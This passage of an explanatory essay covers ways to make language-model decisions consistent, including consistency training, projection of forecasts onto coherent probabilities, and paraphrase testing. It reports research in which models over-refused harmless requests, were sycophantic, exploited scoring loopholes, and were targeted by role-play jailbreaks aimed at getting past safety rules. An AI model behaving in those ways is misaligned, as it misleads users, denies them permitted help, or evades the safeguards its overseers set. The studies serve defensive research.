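The last quantity is zero whenever the three gaps come from a single scale of value, because the gap from X to Y plus the gap from Y to Z must equal the gap from X to Z.

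They trained one version to be almost indifferent to risk and another to be moderately risk-averse, then tested both on portfolio pairs left out of training.

| Measure | Before training | Target β = 0.0001 | Target β = 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β estimated from the model's choices | 0.0091 | 0.00009 | 0.00456 |
| Probability on the permitted letters | 0.902 | 0.996 | 0.991 |
| Identical portfolios | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
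| Transitivity | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Irrelevant options | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

Both versions learned the intended attitude to risk and lost nearly all of their position bias. But in the risk-averse version, five of 120 chains of three portfolios formed cycles, although the training penalized them. Training without the extra consistency terms had produced scores of 0.999 on transitivity and 0.587 on irrelevant options. The extra terms therefore improved the score on irrelevant options but slightly reduced transitivity.

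The fall from 0.920 to 0.800 on irrelevant options is less serious than it looks. The untrained model hardly responded to the portfolios' content. One point of value moved its logits by only 0.039, so even the small logit shift implied by a score of 0.920 was worth about four points. After training, the same calculation gives about 0.6 points for the risk-averse version and 0.1 for the other.

The training took 0.9 hours for the risk-averse version and 2.5 hours for the other, but it covered only portfolio choices, and none of its terms compared two wordings of the same question.

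Google DeepMind researchers have trained models to ignore particular kinds of text. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) took a clean prompt and added something irrelevant, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer or a role-play meant to get around safety rules. They then trained the model to answer the altered prompt as it had answered the clean one. A second method trained the model so that its internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, matched those for the clean prompt.

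Both methods worked about equally well against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, but they differed more on jailbreaks. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5.7% of jailbreaks succeeded after training on answers, compared with 38.1% after training on activations. But the model trained on answers also refused more harmless requests. It answered only 75.5% of those that resembled harmful ones, while the model trained on activations answered 88.3%. A model that learns to treat a disguised request like a plain one may also start refusing requests that only look disguised.

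Later work has extended the approach. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) matches other internal signals, including how much the model attends to each token, and covers more kinds of attack. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), a "student" learns to respond to a jailbreak the way a "teacher" responds to the plain harmful request. These studies mostly concern safety, so they offer little direct evidence about choices between hotels or investments.

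Training can make a model's choices more consistent, but it doesn't guarantee consistency. Teng and colleagues trained models on shuffled lists for three passes through the training data. The share of answers that changed after one shuffle fell from 12% to 5.6% for Gemma and from 20% to 6.0% for Qwen, and had largely stopped falling by the end.

Consistency training can also strengthen the wrong behavior. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied it to models in which they had deliberately created faults. It reduced some erratic faults, such as exploiting loopholes in a task's scoring, but made sycophancy worse. The training can reinforce a fault that already appears across many versions of a prompt, because the faulty answer is then the consistent one.

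### Repairing the answers afterwards

Software can also leave the prompts and the model alone and correct the outputs. Kotawala does this for probabilities that have to fit together, replacing each set of forecasts with the nearest coherent set, a step called projection. For a claim and its negation with forecasts $p$ and $q$, the repair subtracts half of the excess from each:

$$p' = p - \frac{p + q - 1}{2} \qquad\qquad q' = q - \frac{p + q - 1}{2}$$

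When the forecasts for a full list of outcomes add up to more than 1, the software subtracts an equal share of the excess from each, so forecasts of 0.84 and 0.89 become 0.475 and 0.525. It makes a further adjustment if any forecast would fall below zero. In one example, four models each estimated the chance that the largest stock-market launch by an American AI startup in 2026 would come from a different sector. The four sectors covered every possibility, but the estimates added up to 2.50.

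Projection can't make the forecasts worse as a group if the true probabilities are coherent. Coherent forecasts form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two coherent groups of forecasts is also coherent. Moving to the nearest point of a convex set brings the forecasts closer to every point in it, including the true probabilities, and reduces the squared distance to each by at least the square of the distance moved. On 1,770 sets of forecasts with known results, projection reduced the average squared error by 0.018.

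Kotawala compared projection with three remedies that use language models, on questions with a full list of outcomes:

| Remedy | Average distance from coherence | Still more than 0.05 away | Made no better or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.214 | 86% | |
| Giving each model web search results | 0.283 | 87% | 67% |
| Telling each model about the whole list of outcomes | 0.066 | 53% | 17% |
| Asking another model to reconcile the forecasts | 0.028 | 15% | 7% |
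| Projection | 0 (apart from rounding) | 0% | 0% |

The first two remedies were tested on a smaller group of 30 questions, whose forecasts started at an average distance of 0.260. Search results probably failed because they add facts about each outcome but not the requirement that the forecasts add up to 1.

Projection has an advantage in this comparison because it receives the rules linking the questions in a form that software can apply, while the models have to work them out from text. Language models can also do better with more computation. In another experiment, a strong reasoning model that could repeatedly question the other models produced coherent forecasts in all 200 tests, but used almost seven times as many calls. Projection takes about a millisecond and no extra calls.

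Forecasts can be coherent within each wording of a question and still differ between wordings. One wording might yield 0.60 for a claim and 0.40 for its negation, while another yields 0.30 and 0.70. Each pair adds up to 1, so projection doesn't change it, and a decision based on these forecasts could still reverse when the question is reworded. With an added rule that both wordings must receive the same forecast, the nearest coherent answer is their average, 0.45 and 0.55, but the software then has to send the model both wordings every time.

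A similar repair works for cycles in pairwise choices. Suppose X leads Y by 1, Y leads Z by 1, and Z leads X by 0.5. The scores on a single scale that fit these gaps with the least total squared error are each option's average lead over all three options, counting its lead over itself as zero. X scores about 0.17, Y scores 0 and Z scores about -0.17, so the repaired ranking is X, Y, Z. The software has to keep this ranking for shorter lists too, because recomputing the scores from only X and Z would put Z first.

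### Paraphrases cannot be listed in advance

An engineer can test a short list of options in every order, since four options have only 24 orders. A question has too many paraphrases to test them all, so the best available test is a random sample. If a system makes the same choice for both paraphrases in each of 300 randomly chosen pairs, its reversal rate on such pairs is probably below 1%, because a system with a rate of 1% would do this only about 5% of the time. The result may not hold for other kinds of rewording, such as adding spelling mistakes or a long personal story.

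Every method here also depends on someone's judgment of which differences don't matter. Someone makes that judgment when writing the rewriter's rules, deciding which options to list separately, pairing prompts for training, or setting the constraints behind a projection. Pres and colleagues accept that their approach moves the difficulty into specifying how prompts are related, but argue that checking whether two answers agree is easier than writing a good answer. This seems right for answers but is less convincing for prompts, where a small change such as "free" to "without financial burden" can create a different decision problem.

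A model trained to ignore wording may also learn to ignore details that matter. Irpan and colleagues raise this concern about their own method and note that their tests may have missed such a loss of attention to detail. Their training treats the user's stated opinion as irrelevant, which makes sense for an arithmetic question. But when a physician describes a patient and mentions a suspected diagnosis, that opinion is evidence about the patient's condition.

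Engineers therefore need to test small edits that should change the choice as well as ones that shouldn't. In the investment test, the model chooses between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Changing the deadline from "within five years" to "within fifteen years" makes the larger sum available in time. A model that ignored the deadline would make the same choice in both cases, but it would look stable in a test that used only paraphrases.
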